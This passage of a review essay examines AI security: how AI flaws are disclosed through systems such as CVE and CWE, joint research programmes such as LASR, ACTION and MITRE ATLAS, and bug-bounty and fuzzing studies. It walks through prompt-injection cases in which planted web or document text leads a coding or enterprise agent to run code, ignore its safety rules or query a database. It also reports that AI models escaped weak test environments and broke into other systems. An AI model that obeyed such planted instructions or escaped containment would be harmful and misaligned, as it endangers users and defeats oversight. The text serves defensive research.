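Some of these differences concern what an entry would describe. Attacks such as evasion work on almost any model, so reporting that one more image classifier is vulnerable would add no new information. Attackers can also produce a new harmful input for each query, which could mean far more incidents than a catalogue of individual bugs can handle. The importance of a failure also depends on the product. A vision system that confuses red and green is dangerous in a self-driving car but may do little harm when sorting apples at a supermarket checkout.

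Other differences make a report hard to check or act on. Companies keep their models and training data secret, so outsiders often cannot reproduce a failure. The cause may lie in the data, the code or a model borrowed from another company, and it may be impossible to prove which. Defences are often too immature to recommend. The same damage can also come from very different attacks. For example, a thief can steal a model by sending it queries or by copying the file in an ordinary break-in.

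The paper concludes from this that adapting existing reporting systems is "doomed to fail". It proposes that an independent body oversee reports of attacks on AI, and that the reports record which known weaknesses attackers are exploiting. A company could protect its trade secrets by reproducing the same kind of attack on a public model. For example, if a certain string made its private model repeat sensitive training data, the company could demonstrate the attack on a public model, and other companies could then test their own models.

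The conclusion is stronger than the seven differences justify. Cybersecurity already lists kinds of weakness in a catalogue called the CWE, separately from individual flaws, which receive CVE numbers. In 2024 MITRE, which maintains the CWE, added an entry for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read (MITRE, 2024). It was still revising the entry in April 2026. The CWE can record that nearly every model has a certain weakness without giving each model its own number. It cannot make a secret model available for testing or show where a failure came from, so those objections still stand.

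Longpre and colleagues want a reporting system that also covers unintended harms, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and racial bias in medical imaging. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would keep a public record of known flaws and how developers responded. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) also argues for a wider system, and defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Since companies and users may disagree about what a model's design covers, the proposal includes a process for judging which reports are valid.

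A wider reporting system would catch many problems that security rules leave out. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of the companies accept reports of such problems. But the incident database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy harms compared with technical flaws that companies quietly fixed.

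### What companies and the CVE Program accept

In the sample that Piao and colleagues studied, 36% of companies had no public way to report a flaw of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Where policies did name a type of AI problem, they treated some types much more favourably than others:

| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
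| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of an AI flaw when it breaks an ordinary security rule, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They are more reluctant when the only result is a bad answer. Disclosure policies can also lag years behind research. Academics published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

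The people who run the CVE system have made a similar distinction. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group presented draft guidance in October 2025 on when flaws in AI products should receive a CVE number. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Under a policy published the next month, OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to serious flaws in software that it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations.

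NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model responding to a harmful prompt is doing what its training prepared it to do, and that the application should have controlled access or filtered the prompt. Similarly, if a website lets strangers send harmful commands to its database, the fault lies with the website, because the database is working as designed. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a deliberately poisoned model, because people can identify the specific faulty file and stop using it. NVIDIA sells AI products, so it has an interest in keeping models out of a public list of flaws, but its argument also explains why a CVE number for every jailbreak would help few users.

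In 2026 the CVE Program gave much of its attention to using AI to find flaws in ordinary code. More than 700 people registered for its online forum on the subject that July, according to the CVE Program's notes (2026). The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let companies that build the most advanced models assign CVE numbers themselves, for an initial six months. They would have to supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, warn the supplier before publishing and, where feasible, suggest a repair. If the supplier had no numbering authority and nobody else had assigned a number within 72 hours, the AI company could do so. These conditions would hold AI companies to the security community's standards of proof and secrecy when they report flaws in other people's software, but they don't establish how anyone should report a flaw in a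 model.

### Whether AI security is part of cybersecurity

The participants in the 2022 workshop included security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials. They agreed that existing processes were probably broad enough for many AI flaws and saw no need for separate ones. James Dempsey, one of the organisers, and his Stanford colleague Andrew Grotto had already argued for using existing processes. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, they write that applying established disclosure policies would make organisations more aware of weaknesses they often overlook.

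Sinha and colleagues make the most detailed case for joining the two fields. Attackers look for the easiest way into a system, whether through the model or the surrounding code, so a red team that tests only one will miss attacks. Cybersecurity also has established rules for testing and disclosure, and it has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices.

One review suggests how separate the two fields have been. None of its 69 papers on traditional red teams reported an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none described preparing the exercise with the system's owner or scanning the wider system for weaknesses. Some teams may have done this work without reporting it, but the papers still offer each community little information about the other's part of the job.

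People on the other side of the dispute argue that a model's behaviour comes from its data rather than from code a programmer wrote, so a process designed for coding mistakes will direct attention to the wrong things. Some want separate disclosure centres and reward programmes for AI. They fear that forcing a young field into cybersecurity's structure would slow it down.

The workshop's own report gives them some support. Several participants thought AI flaws were in some respects more like algorithmic bias than ordinary software flaws, and the report advises security staff to learn from researchers who study how poor data and design choices lead to unfair results. It also says that attacks can be hard to tell from normal use. For example, sunglasses can make a facial recognition system fail in the same way whether a person wears them to confuse it or to block the sun.

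The two sides disagree more about institutions than about expertise. Sinha and colleagues want a single field, but they still advise red teams to consult psychologists about mental-health harms and chemists or virologists about weapons. *Mind the Gap* calls for a new body to oversee reports, but also for AI developers to use ordinary security measures. Both sides rely mainly on argument and analogy, and neither has compared how many flaws get fixed under each arrangement.

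### A hidden instruction in a coding assistant

Piao and colleagues mention a flaw that is a good test of both positions. It was in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and it let an attacker use prompt injection to make the agent run any code. Cursor's disclosure policy included nothing about AI flaws, but the company patched this one.

Suppose a developer asks such an agent to summarise a web page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to download and run a harmful program. Cybersecurity's usual process handles this well. The attacker only needs a page that the agent will read, not gradients or access to the model, and one page that reliably triggers the download is enough to prove the flaw. The finder can report it privately, the company can change the editor so that the agent asks permission before running anything, and users can install the update, all without anyone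 having to understand why the model followed the instruction.

But the model may still follow hidden instructions after the update. Another page might cause it to send out private files with a tool that needs no permission, or to describe a harmful command so innocently that the developer approves it. To learn how likely this is, someone has to try many wordings and measure how often they work. Retraining might lower the rate without bringing it to zero. This machine-learning problem remains even though the original report is correctly marked "fixed".

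Now suppose that the hidden text only tells the agent to recommend bad software. No program runs and no data leaks, so many security teams would reject the report. Under Amazon's policy, for instance, some AI problems have "no clear application security impact". The developer has still received dishonest advice, and a specialist in bias or safety could better judge how much harm it might do. A company could sensibly send the first report to its security team and the second to the people who study its model's behaviour. But if the two groups never compared the reports, neither might notice that both came from the same weakness.

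## How joint research programmes have been organised

A joint programme gives AI researchers and security specialists a reason to compare what they know, but its rules affect how much they can share. Funders usually influence the choice of problems. Secrecy limits who can work on them, contracts limit who can publish, and short projects leave participants little time to learn the other field. Programmes in Britain, the United States and the European Union have handled these matters differently.

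### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) on 25 November 2024. It is a partnership of organisations in several cities, although McFadden said in *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech*, an address to a NATO conference in London, that it was at the University of Oxford.

The launch announcement, reprinted in ADS's *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* (2024), lists ten partners in LASR. Six are government bodies: the Foreign Office, the science department, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defence ministry's research laboratory, and the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The others are Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI and data science) and Plexal, a company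 that runs programmes for start-ups.

LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* explains how the partners divide the work. Oxford does research and trains new researchers. A centre at Queen's University Belfast works with companies on security products that use AI. The Turing Institute arranges research at other universities, and Plexal deals with industry.

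Most of this work concerns protecting AI systems. Plexal defines AI security as defending models, and the applications built on them, against hostile actions. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* lists three research areas: the supply chain for models, AI agents, and the computers and networks that AI runs on. Only the Belfast centre's work clearly includes using AI to protect other software. Judging LASR mainly by the number of flaws it gets fixed in ordinary programs would therefore be unfair.

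### LASR's money and members

LASR began with £8.22 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which several government departments share. The Foreign Office leads the programme, but in a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, Doughty (2024) says that departments developed the idea jointly and that its governance should let it inform all of them. The launch announcement did not include the period the money had to cover.

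The UK government called LASR's model "catalytic", meaning that public money would pay for the start and attract more from industry. Its *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025) also uses the word to mean that the fund tries out solutions that departments can later adopt on a larger scale. LASR could attract industry money without producing solutions that departments adopt, or the reverse.

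In 2025 the network equipment company Cisco became LASR's first technology partner. LASR describes a collaboration with Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC on research and demonstration projects in North West England. Cisco and the government also sponsored programmes for small firms. According to Plexal, Cisco provided technical advice. The announcements do not include a figure for Cisco's contribution, so nobody outside the partnership can tell how much private money the £8.22 million attracted.

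LASR's future funding is also hard to determine from outside. Jarvis (2026), a written statement by the security minister, sets out three years of allocations for the parent fund but does not list LASR separately. The cyber and technology budget, the likeliest source of LASR's money, falls 15%, from £118.5 million in 2026–27 to £100.5 million in 2028–29. The government may also move up to a fifth of the allocations for the last two years to other priorities. But LASR is small enough to grow even as that budget shrinks. Its entire starting sum was less than 7% of what the fund spent on cyber and technology in 2024–25 alone.

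The move to three-year budgets may help LASR more than the cut hurts it. The fund used to allocate money annually, which is awkward for a programme that trains doctoral students over several years. The UK government's *Integrated Security Fund (ISF)* (2026) states that some of the fund's programmes are too sensitive to publish their spending details, so public totals may never be complete.

LASR's core membership looks stable. In early 2026, Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* named Plexal, Oxford, the Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and the government, along with other universities and companies that take part as needed. It did not list the government departments involved, so it is unclear whether all six original public bodies remained active. LASR also opened an online community for researchers and companies to exchange ideas, but has since archived it.

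### Who sets the questions and who may publish

The best public evidence of how the British partners commission research is The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), a call for proposals that closed that September. The call came out about three months before LASR launched and does not mention it, so its terms may differ from those LASR researchers later accepted. But the Institute was already working closely with government agencies on AI security, and it went on to manage research for LASR.

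The call listed 39 topics and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Academics could propose their own methods, but the Institute and its partners had already chosen the questions. One topic was how much training data an attacker would need to control to poison future models. In 2025, researchers from the Turing Institute, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that about 250 documents could be enough. The call may not have led to that paper, but the overlap suggests that the topic was well chosen.

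Only British universities and research institutes could apply. The work was unclassified, so researchers did not need formal security clearance, although the government could ask them to pass a basic check. Each project had a technical partner from the programme and regular progress meetings. This let academics learn what worried government security staff, as long as the staff could discuss it at an unclassified level.

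Researchers had to deliver a final report and any source code they wrote, and they needed the programme's approval before publishing. The Institute promised not to withhold approval unreasonably. This rule is a compromise between machine learning researchers' habit of publishing immediately and security specialists' caution, and how well it works depends on how officials interpret "unreasonably". The call also encouraged researchers to report dead ends, which academics tend to leave out of their papers. The contract terms, which would settle who owned the results, were available only on request.

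The rules did little to bring newcomers into the field. Projects lasted three to six months, and each university had to confirm that it already employed the researcher and would not need to recruit anyone. The Institute also wanted a theorist to lead each project. These terms were a sensible way to get quick answers from existing experts, but they would give a machine-learning researcher little time to learn how attackers behave.

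LASR chooses the problems for its company programmes differently. Plexal invites firms to describe the difficulties they face in adopting AI and to send real examples of weaknesses, which can influence later work. Cisco had a more direct influence. LASR (2025) asked small companies to work on a secure way for AI agents to find one another and prove their identities, a problem it said drew on Cisco's "Internet of Agents" initiative. A large network company should know a good deal about how customers will connect agents, but it also benefits if public money and small firms help solve problems that hold back its products.

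### What LASR has produced

The results of programmes for small firms are the easiest to trace. LASR (2024) names six companies that joined its first programme, LASR Validate, in 2025. One of them, Pytilia, was working on a known bottleneck, false alarms from AI models that detect unusual events. When a human analyst marks an alert as false, its system learns from the decision and is meant to filter out similar alerts.

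A ten-week programme on AI agents followed later in 2025. Plexal offered participants money, mentoring and access to tools while they built and tested their ideas. LASR then chose three companies for the next programme, which spent eight weeks on the AI supply chain. Secure Agentics monitors agents and intervenes when they misbehave. Tikos Technologies looks for signs of vulnerabilities in the internal workings of models. Mind Foundry, which began at Oxford, turns complex sensor data into advice for people in defence and national security.

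LASR was still recruiting in 2026, with a call on supply-chain security open until July. Plexal had given a deadline of 5 January for its own call on the same subject, which may have been a separate round. The page advertising LASR's call listed no vacancies for doctoral students.

Oxford's research will take longer to assess. The University of Oxford announced in *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* that an initial group of ten doctoral students would have support from the departments of computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics. An Oxford doctorate normally takes three or four years, so even a student who started on the day of the launch would probably still be working on it in December 2026.

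Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre was meant to study supply chains and how ready countries are for AI-related attacks. It has since drafted a test that countries can use to find gaps in their AI cybersecurity. The work was part of a wider programme with the British government, so the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) may deserve only part of the credit.

By late 2026, LASR had brought organisations together and helped at least nine small companies develop their ideas. There is little public evidence on whether those companies' customers are now harder to attack.

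### An American university institute

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a more academic programme. In May 2023 it announced $20 million over five years for the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION). The University of California, Santa Barbara, leads a group of universities in developing AI agents that help people find weaknesses, detect attacks and respond to them. Unlike most of LASR's work, ACTION's research is mainly about using AI to protect other systems.

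The NSF set the theme, with the Department of Homeland Security and IBM as partners in the funding round, and academics proposed the research. This gives scientists more freedom than a list of 39 questions does, but the staff who defend real networks have less say. NSF-funded researchers are expected to publish, and their work is ordinarily unclassified. American law usually lets universities keep the rights to inventions they make with federal grants.

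ACTION addresses the skills gap mainly by letting researchers and students from both fields work on the same problems for five years, long enough for a student to become competent in both. Its director, Giovanni Vigna, has also spent his career moving between universities, companies and hackers. According to the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), the programme for a conference on research priorities, he teaches at Santa Barbara, co-founded a company that sold protection against malicious software, and founded the hacking team Shellphish, which later became a finalist in the government's AI Cyber Challenge. Since 2003 he has also run a yearly hacking contest for students that attracts dozens of teams.

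Vigna was still the institute's director in April 2026, and the original grant should run until 2028. The programme for the conference, which the NSF had requested, suggests that five-year grants have left some questions open. One of the first sessions was an attempt to define "AI security" and separate it from ordinary cybersecurity and AI safety. Another speaker's topic was the need for shorter research cycles. A five-year institute can train people well but struggle to keep up with models that change every few months.

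### A shared catalogue of attacks

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the catalogue of software weaknesses, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020 with Microsoft and about a dozen other organisations. The matrix is a table of methods for attacking machine-learning systems. In its announcement, Microsoft cited its interviews with 28 organisations as a reason for the project. MITRE renamed the matrix ATLAS in 2021 and has continued to expand it.

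ATLAS takes its structure from ATT&CK, an older MITRE catalogue that security staff use to describe how attackers break into organisations, move between computers and steal data. Each entry in ATT&CK describes a technique and the purpose it serves. ATLAS describes attacks such as poisoning, evasion and prompt injection in the same way. The original partners chose this format so that security analysts could study attacks on models without first learning a new way of describing attacks.

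*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using the ATLAS and ATT&CK catalogues together. Suppose a company's AI agent can read internal documents and query a customer database. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the agent is likely to retrieve, gets the agent to ignore its safety rules, and uses the agent's access to query the database. ATLAS describes these steps. If the attacker then steals a password, keeps a foothold in the network and copies the data out, ATT&CK describes those steps. A red team that planned its exercise with only one catalogue would probably miss half of the attack.

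Under this design, participants don't need to share an office or a contract, and anyone can read the catalogue for free. Companies can suggest additions, and MITRE's editors decide what to include. The Turing Institute acknowledged in its call that its own work had benefited from ATLAS, so the catalogue was useful beyond the organisations that made it.

Companies are reluctant to publish accounts of attacks on their own systems. In 2024 MITRE and a group of companies began a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents, in which contributors can submit details anonymously and receive information from other members. MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base also includes case studies from researchers' and companies' own tests. These show that an attack is possible, but not how often criminals use it.

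A shared vocabulary helps with part of the skills gap. An analyst who has read the catalogue's entry on poisoning is less likely to assume that an attacker must first break into the company's network. But analysts also need practice to detect attacks, and a catalogue cannot give them that. Microsoft has since set up an alliance with universities and regional experts to do some of the practical testing, as Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

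### Exercises and a playbook

CISA concentrated on what people should do during an attack. It already ran the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which government agencies and companies share warnings and plan responses. In June 2024 the collaborative held its first exercise on AI, a tabletop exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through an invented incident and decided what they would do. It held a second exercise that September.

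CISA used the results to write its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which it published in January 2025 after consulting about 150 specialists. Participation is voluntary, and the playbook explains what information companies should share about an attack on an AI system or a newly discovered weakness, and what CISA will do with it.

Companies also need to know who will see the information they share. They can attach one of a standard set of labels, which range from allowing publication to restricting the information to named recipients. The playbook relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies from some of the legal risks of sharing, but the Act lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress extended it.

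An exercise can reveal misunderstandings that a survey would miss. If the security team wants to disconnect a compromised model but its developers insist on first finding out which data caused the problem, both sides will discover the disagreement before a real attack. But participants spend hours together rather than years, and they practise coordination more than technical skills. The participants in the two exercises also already specialised in the subject. Apart from the published playbook, the exercises would do little for a developer who has never heard of adversarial machine learning.

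### Research visits in Europe

The European Union funds the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a network of universities, research institutes and companies that began in 2022 under the leadership of CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre. The network's members do open academic research on making AI safe and secure, and its mobility programme pays for doctoral students and more experienced researchers to spend time at another institution.

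Such visits were still leading to papers in 2026. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on protecting exercises against cheating with AI, acknowledges the mobility programme's support for Tobias Braun's research visit. A visit can pass on practical habits that never appear in a paper, such as how a security group checks that an attack works. But the scheme does not guarantee that people cross between fields, since a machine-learning researcher may visit another machine-learning group.

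### How the designs compare

| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses the problems | Secret material | Results | Contact between the fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR | British security fund, with support from Cisco | Government, research partners and companies | Intelligence agencies take part; the Turing's 2024 call covered unclassified work | The Turing's 2024 terms required approval to publish | Doctorates, short projects and programmes for small firms |
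| ACTION | NSF and its funding partners | Academics, within a theme set by the funders | Ordinarily none | Researchers publish; universities usually own inventions | Shared projects and student training over five years |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE's sponsors; companies contribute staff time | MITRE and contributors | Companies can share incidents anonymously | A free public catalogue | A common vocabulary |
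| CISA's collaborative | US government; companies contribute staff time | CISA and participants | Labels restrict who sees each report | A public playbook | Short exercises and shared reports |
| ELSA | European Union | Member institutions | Ordinarily none | Academic papers | Research visits |

More intensive programmes reach fewer people. Oxford's first group had ten doctoral students, while any security analyst can read ATLAS online. Doctoral students might learn to measure how often an attack succeeds, build a defence and judge whether a real attacker would bother using the attack, and ATLAS readers get a reliable introduction. An employer with no AI security staff needs both kinds of training, because its existing staff must know when to call a specialist and specialists must be available.

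None of these designs does much about employers who put accuracy and quick delivery ahead of security. Better training for developers won't help much unless they also have the time and authority to apply it. LASR comes closest, since it asks companies which problems they face and helps small firms sell products that might solve them.

Joint programmes can also be led by people who know both fields. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that government research agencies such as DARPA and Britain's ARIA recruit three programme managers with track records in both machine learning and security. They would fund research on protecting models from tampering, including contests between attackers and defenders, and companies would contribute private data and access to their models. Because these managers would choose the problems, they could reject proposals that assume an unrealistic attacker or use weak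 statistics.

Some people have experience in both fields, including two speakers at the 2026 conference. Hyrum Anderson has a doctorate in electrical engineering, focused on signal processing and machine learning. He worked at national laboratories and security companies, helped set up Microsoft's AI red team, and co-founded a conference on machine learning in security. Kathleen Fisher led DARPA's information office, then set up a research centre on AI and cybersecurity at the think tank RAND, and now runs ARIA. But the organisers invited them because of their experience, so their careers are not evidence of how common such moves are. Both built most of their expertise before the newer programmes existed.

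### What programme records leave out

Public bodies and companies have good reasons to publish a programme's membership, budget and activities, which are easy to count and show that the organisers did what they promised. Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* (2025), for example, reports that LASR's team met the head of GCHQ and others at a security conference in San Francisco. Such a meeting may or may not lead to important research.

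Even a published paper is hard to credit to one programme. *Fighting Fire with Fire* acknowledges six sources of support, including the European mobility programme, a German research cluster and two grants for computing. If each funder listed the paper among its results, a reader adding up the lists would count it six times. The acknowledgements also cannot show whether Braun would have written much the same paper without the visit.

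The Integrated Security Fund's annual report credits its programmes with helping to block more than 20 million malicious attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure and services, but it doesn't estimate how many of these Ukraine's existing defences would have stopped anyway. The report describes evaluations of the fund's riskier programmes, its support for women's rights organisations and its role in peace processes, but none specifically about AI security.

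LASR's partners could produce better evidence with few changes. In the Turing Institute's call, a panel scored and ranked every proposal and kept a reserve list. The proposals just above and just below the cut-off should have been similar in quality, so the Institute could follow both groups and compare what they achieved. Plexal could do the same with companies, perhaps by testing whether their products detect hidden triggers that an independent team has planted in a set of models.

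One round would include far too few companies for a reliable comparison. If all three companies in the supply-chain programme passed such a test and three rejected applicants all failed, Fisher's exact test would still give a p-value of 0.10. With six companies in each group, the size of the Validate programme, the same perfect split would give 0.002, but real results are rarely that clear-cut. The organisers would need to use the same test over several years and keep in touch with rejected applicants.

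In October 2026, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, with 420 signatories, responded to cases in which AI models had escaped weak test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It called for AI and security experts to help set up an international body that would standardise ways of containing models and keep a record of containment failures, to be made public eventually. Researchers could use this record to check whether laboratories that adopted the joint advice had fewer escapes than those that did not, if both groups reported their failures honestly.

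## Why mixed expertise might find more flaws: theory and bug bounty studies

Joint programmes are based on the assumption that AI researchers and security specialists can together find flaws that either group would miss. The theory is that people tend to find the kinds of flaws they know how to look for, so a second searcher with the same training will rediscover much of what the first one found, while someone with different training will look for other kinds.

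### Two specialists and 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 50 flaws of type A and 50 of type B. An A specialist finds 60% of the A flaws and 10% of the B flaws, and a B specialist does the reverse. Either specialist would find 35 flaws working alone.

If two A specialists search independently, the chance that both miss a given A flaw is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so they find an average of 84% of the A flaws, which is 42. The chance that both miss a given B flaw is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so they find an average of 19% of the B flaws, which is 9.5, for a total of 51.5. If an A specialist works with a B specialist, the chance that both miss any given flaw is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, and the pair finds an average of 64.

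Real searches are rarely independent. Some flaws are easy for everyone, which makes searchers overlap more, but a well-organised pair can divide up the code and overlap less. The mixed pair does better in each case:

| Overlap between the searches | Two of the same kind | One of each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Independent | 51.5 | 64 | 12.5 |
| As much as possible | 35 | 60 | 25 |

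At most, the two A specialists' findings overlap completely, so the second finds the same 35 flaws as the first and adds none, while a B specialist would still add 25.

If the specialists search independently, the mixed pair loses its advantage over two A specialists once type A makes up more than about 69% of the flaws. If 90 of the 100 were type A, for example, two A specialists would find 77.5 on average and the mixed pair would still find 64. A company whose software mostly contains ordinary coding mistakes might therefore gain more from a second security specialist than from an AI researcher.

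Limited repair capacity can also cancel the gain. If the company can repair only 30 flaws, it will fix 30 whether it uses either pair or a single specialist. But the mixed pair gives the company more flaws to choose from, so the ones it fixes might be more serious.

### More machines running the same search

Fuzzing gives a good measure of the effect of adding more of the same kind of testing. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They fuzzed one set of 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, for six hours per program and repeated the experiment 20 times.

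They estimated how long 512 machines would take by dividing the recorded times by 512, rather than by running the fuzzers on hundreds of machines at once. Dividing this way assumes that the machines share every discovery immediately and waste no effort on coordination. The method therefore leads almost automatically to the result that 512 machines would take under a minute to expose the same vulnerabilities that one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

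Each time the number of machines doubled, the number of new flaws found rose by roughly the same amount. Finding steadily more new flaws in the same time therefore required exponentially more machines.

Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model. If each random input has a probability *p* of triggering a flaw, the probability of finding that flaw within *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one flaw appears about once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on, the fuzzer soon finds the easy ones, and then each doubling of the number of inputs lets it find roughly one more. The pattern depends on this spread of difficulty and would not hold if all the flaws were equally hard to find or only one remained.

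A different method can change *p* itself. Random inputs might trigger a flaw once in a billion attempts, while a person reading the code might notice it in an afternoon. When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter about their results, several recommended better fuzzers or combinations of techniques rather than more machines. One pointed out that a fuzzer given the grammar of its inputs can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power.

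This is a good argument for using several methods, but a single security team could do that without bringing in people from another field. AI researchers would help if they could build or improve a method the team lacked.

Sharing results also mattered. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers that learned from their own earlier inputs. When these fuzzers did not share useful inputs, adding machines helped them little more than it helped fuzzers that learned nothing. The experiment measured how much code the fuzzers reached, not how many flaws they found.

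### Why bug bounties look for newcomers

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) looked for similar effects among people by studying 35 public bug bounty programmes on the website HackerOne. They wanted to test a theory by Brady and colleagues that each person who examines a piece of software brings different skills and habits, and so tries things that nobody else would.

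The number of rewarded flaws rose in proportion to the number of participants raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many participants had about 2.14 times as many rewarded flaws.

But individual participants soon ran into diminishing returns. Within one programme, the probability of reaching a *k*th discovery fell in proportion to *k*^−1.85, while the total reward rose only as *k*^1.40, so the expected payoff, their product, fell as *k*^−0.45. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly, as *k*^0.19, so it made sense for people to move between programmes. They seem to have done so. In the simplest statistical model, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing one.

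Maillart and colleagues concluded that searchers complement one another and are not simply interchangeable. They advised companies to spend money on recruiting newcomers instead of keeping people who had already done well. They also criticised Uber for using its bounty programme to find people to hire, because this might discourage everyone who did not expect a job.

These data fit the theory but do not establish it. They include no measure of anyone's skills, and a newcomer may find more flaws just by having fresh time and enthusiasm. The exponent of 1.10 also needs another explanation. If people with a fixed range of abilities search the same program independently, each extra person should add less on average, because others will already have found more of the flaws. The more than proportional increase may arise because participants encourage one another, or because bounty programmes with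 more flaws or better rewards attract more people.

### What insiders and outsiders find

Security reports on browsers offer more direct evidence that different people find different flaws. For *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders sent in 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. The types of flaws outsiders found differed significantly from those the companies' own teams found.

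In the versions released to ordinary users, a second person independently reported only 8.6% of the flaws in Chromium and 9.3% of those in Firefox. These figures are low partly because developers patched flaws before anyone else could find them. Patches for these flaws took an average of 81 days in Chromium and 74 days in Firefox. The share of flaws with a second finder was 4.3% in Chromium's development versions, where patches took only 12 days, and 12.4% in Firefox's, where they took 103 days.

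Skill may not be the only reason for the difference between insiders and outsiders. Employees can see plans and test code before release, and outsiders have a financial reason to look for whatever pays best. Outsiders also reported different types of flaws from those that attackers exploited, so a wider search may protect users less than the number of extra flaws implies. Atefi and colleagues suggest paying outsiders more to look for the kinds of flaws that attackers use.

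In 2018, Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people to find out why the results differ. Some were software testers, who examine programs before release, and others were hackers, who examine them afterwards. The two groups followed similar steps but got different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. This finding supports the theory behind the worked example, although 25 interviews cannot show how many extra flaws a mixed team would find.

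*The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a later study of how teams organise their searches, adapted the process that Votipka's team had described by adding a step for choosing which software to examine. It reported evidence that teams were more effective when they searched broadly before committing a lot of effort to one program. A joint team with the right mix of skills could therefore still do badly because of how it divides the work.

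All these studies compare people who already work in testing or security. The knowledge gap between a hacker and a software tester may be much smaller than the gap between a hacker and someone who designs language models. A larger gap could mean that the two find fewer of the same flaws, but the AI researcher might also find very few flaws without help.

### The cost of paying outsiders

Bounties can look like a cheap way to widen a search. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of payments for flaws in two browsers:

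| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average per bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories | 28% | 24% |

They compared these costs with the cost of hiring. SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that the bounty programs cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team would cost about $500. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, but its most productive internal researcher found 263 flaws.

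The comparison favours bounties because it leaves out much of the work. The daily figures count rewards but not the wages of staff who check the reports, and companies pay nothing for outsiders' unsuccessful searches. According to Finifter and colleagues, most people who earned a reward had earned only one, and bounty hunting typically paid less than a full-time job. A joint programme that employs AI researchers must pay them whether or not they find anything, so bounty prices are a poor guide to its cost per flaw.

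The terms have also changed since 2013, when Firefox paid a flat $3,000. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $20,000 for a serious flaw. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires people to supply a simple test case that reproduces the problem to receive a reward, because Mozilla wanted its staff to spend less time checking theoretical concerns.

### A trial of security testers with and without AI

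A controlled trial can separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, in which testers break into a system with permission and report the weaknesses they find. The researchers paired them mainly by testing experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use the AI agent Claude Code, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, and the other could not use any language model.

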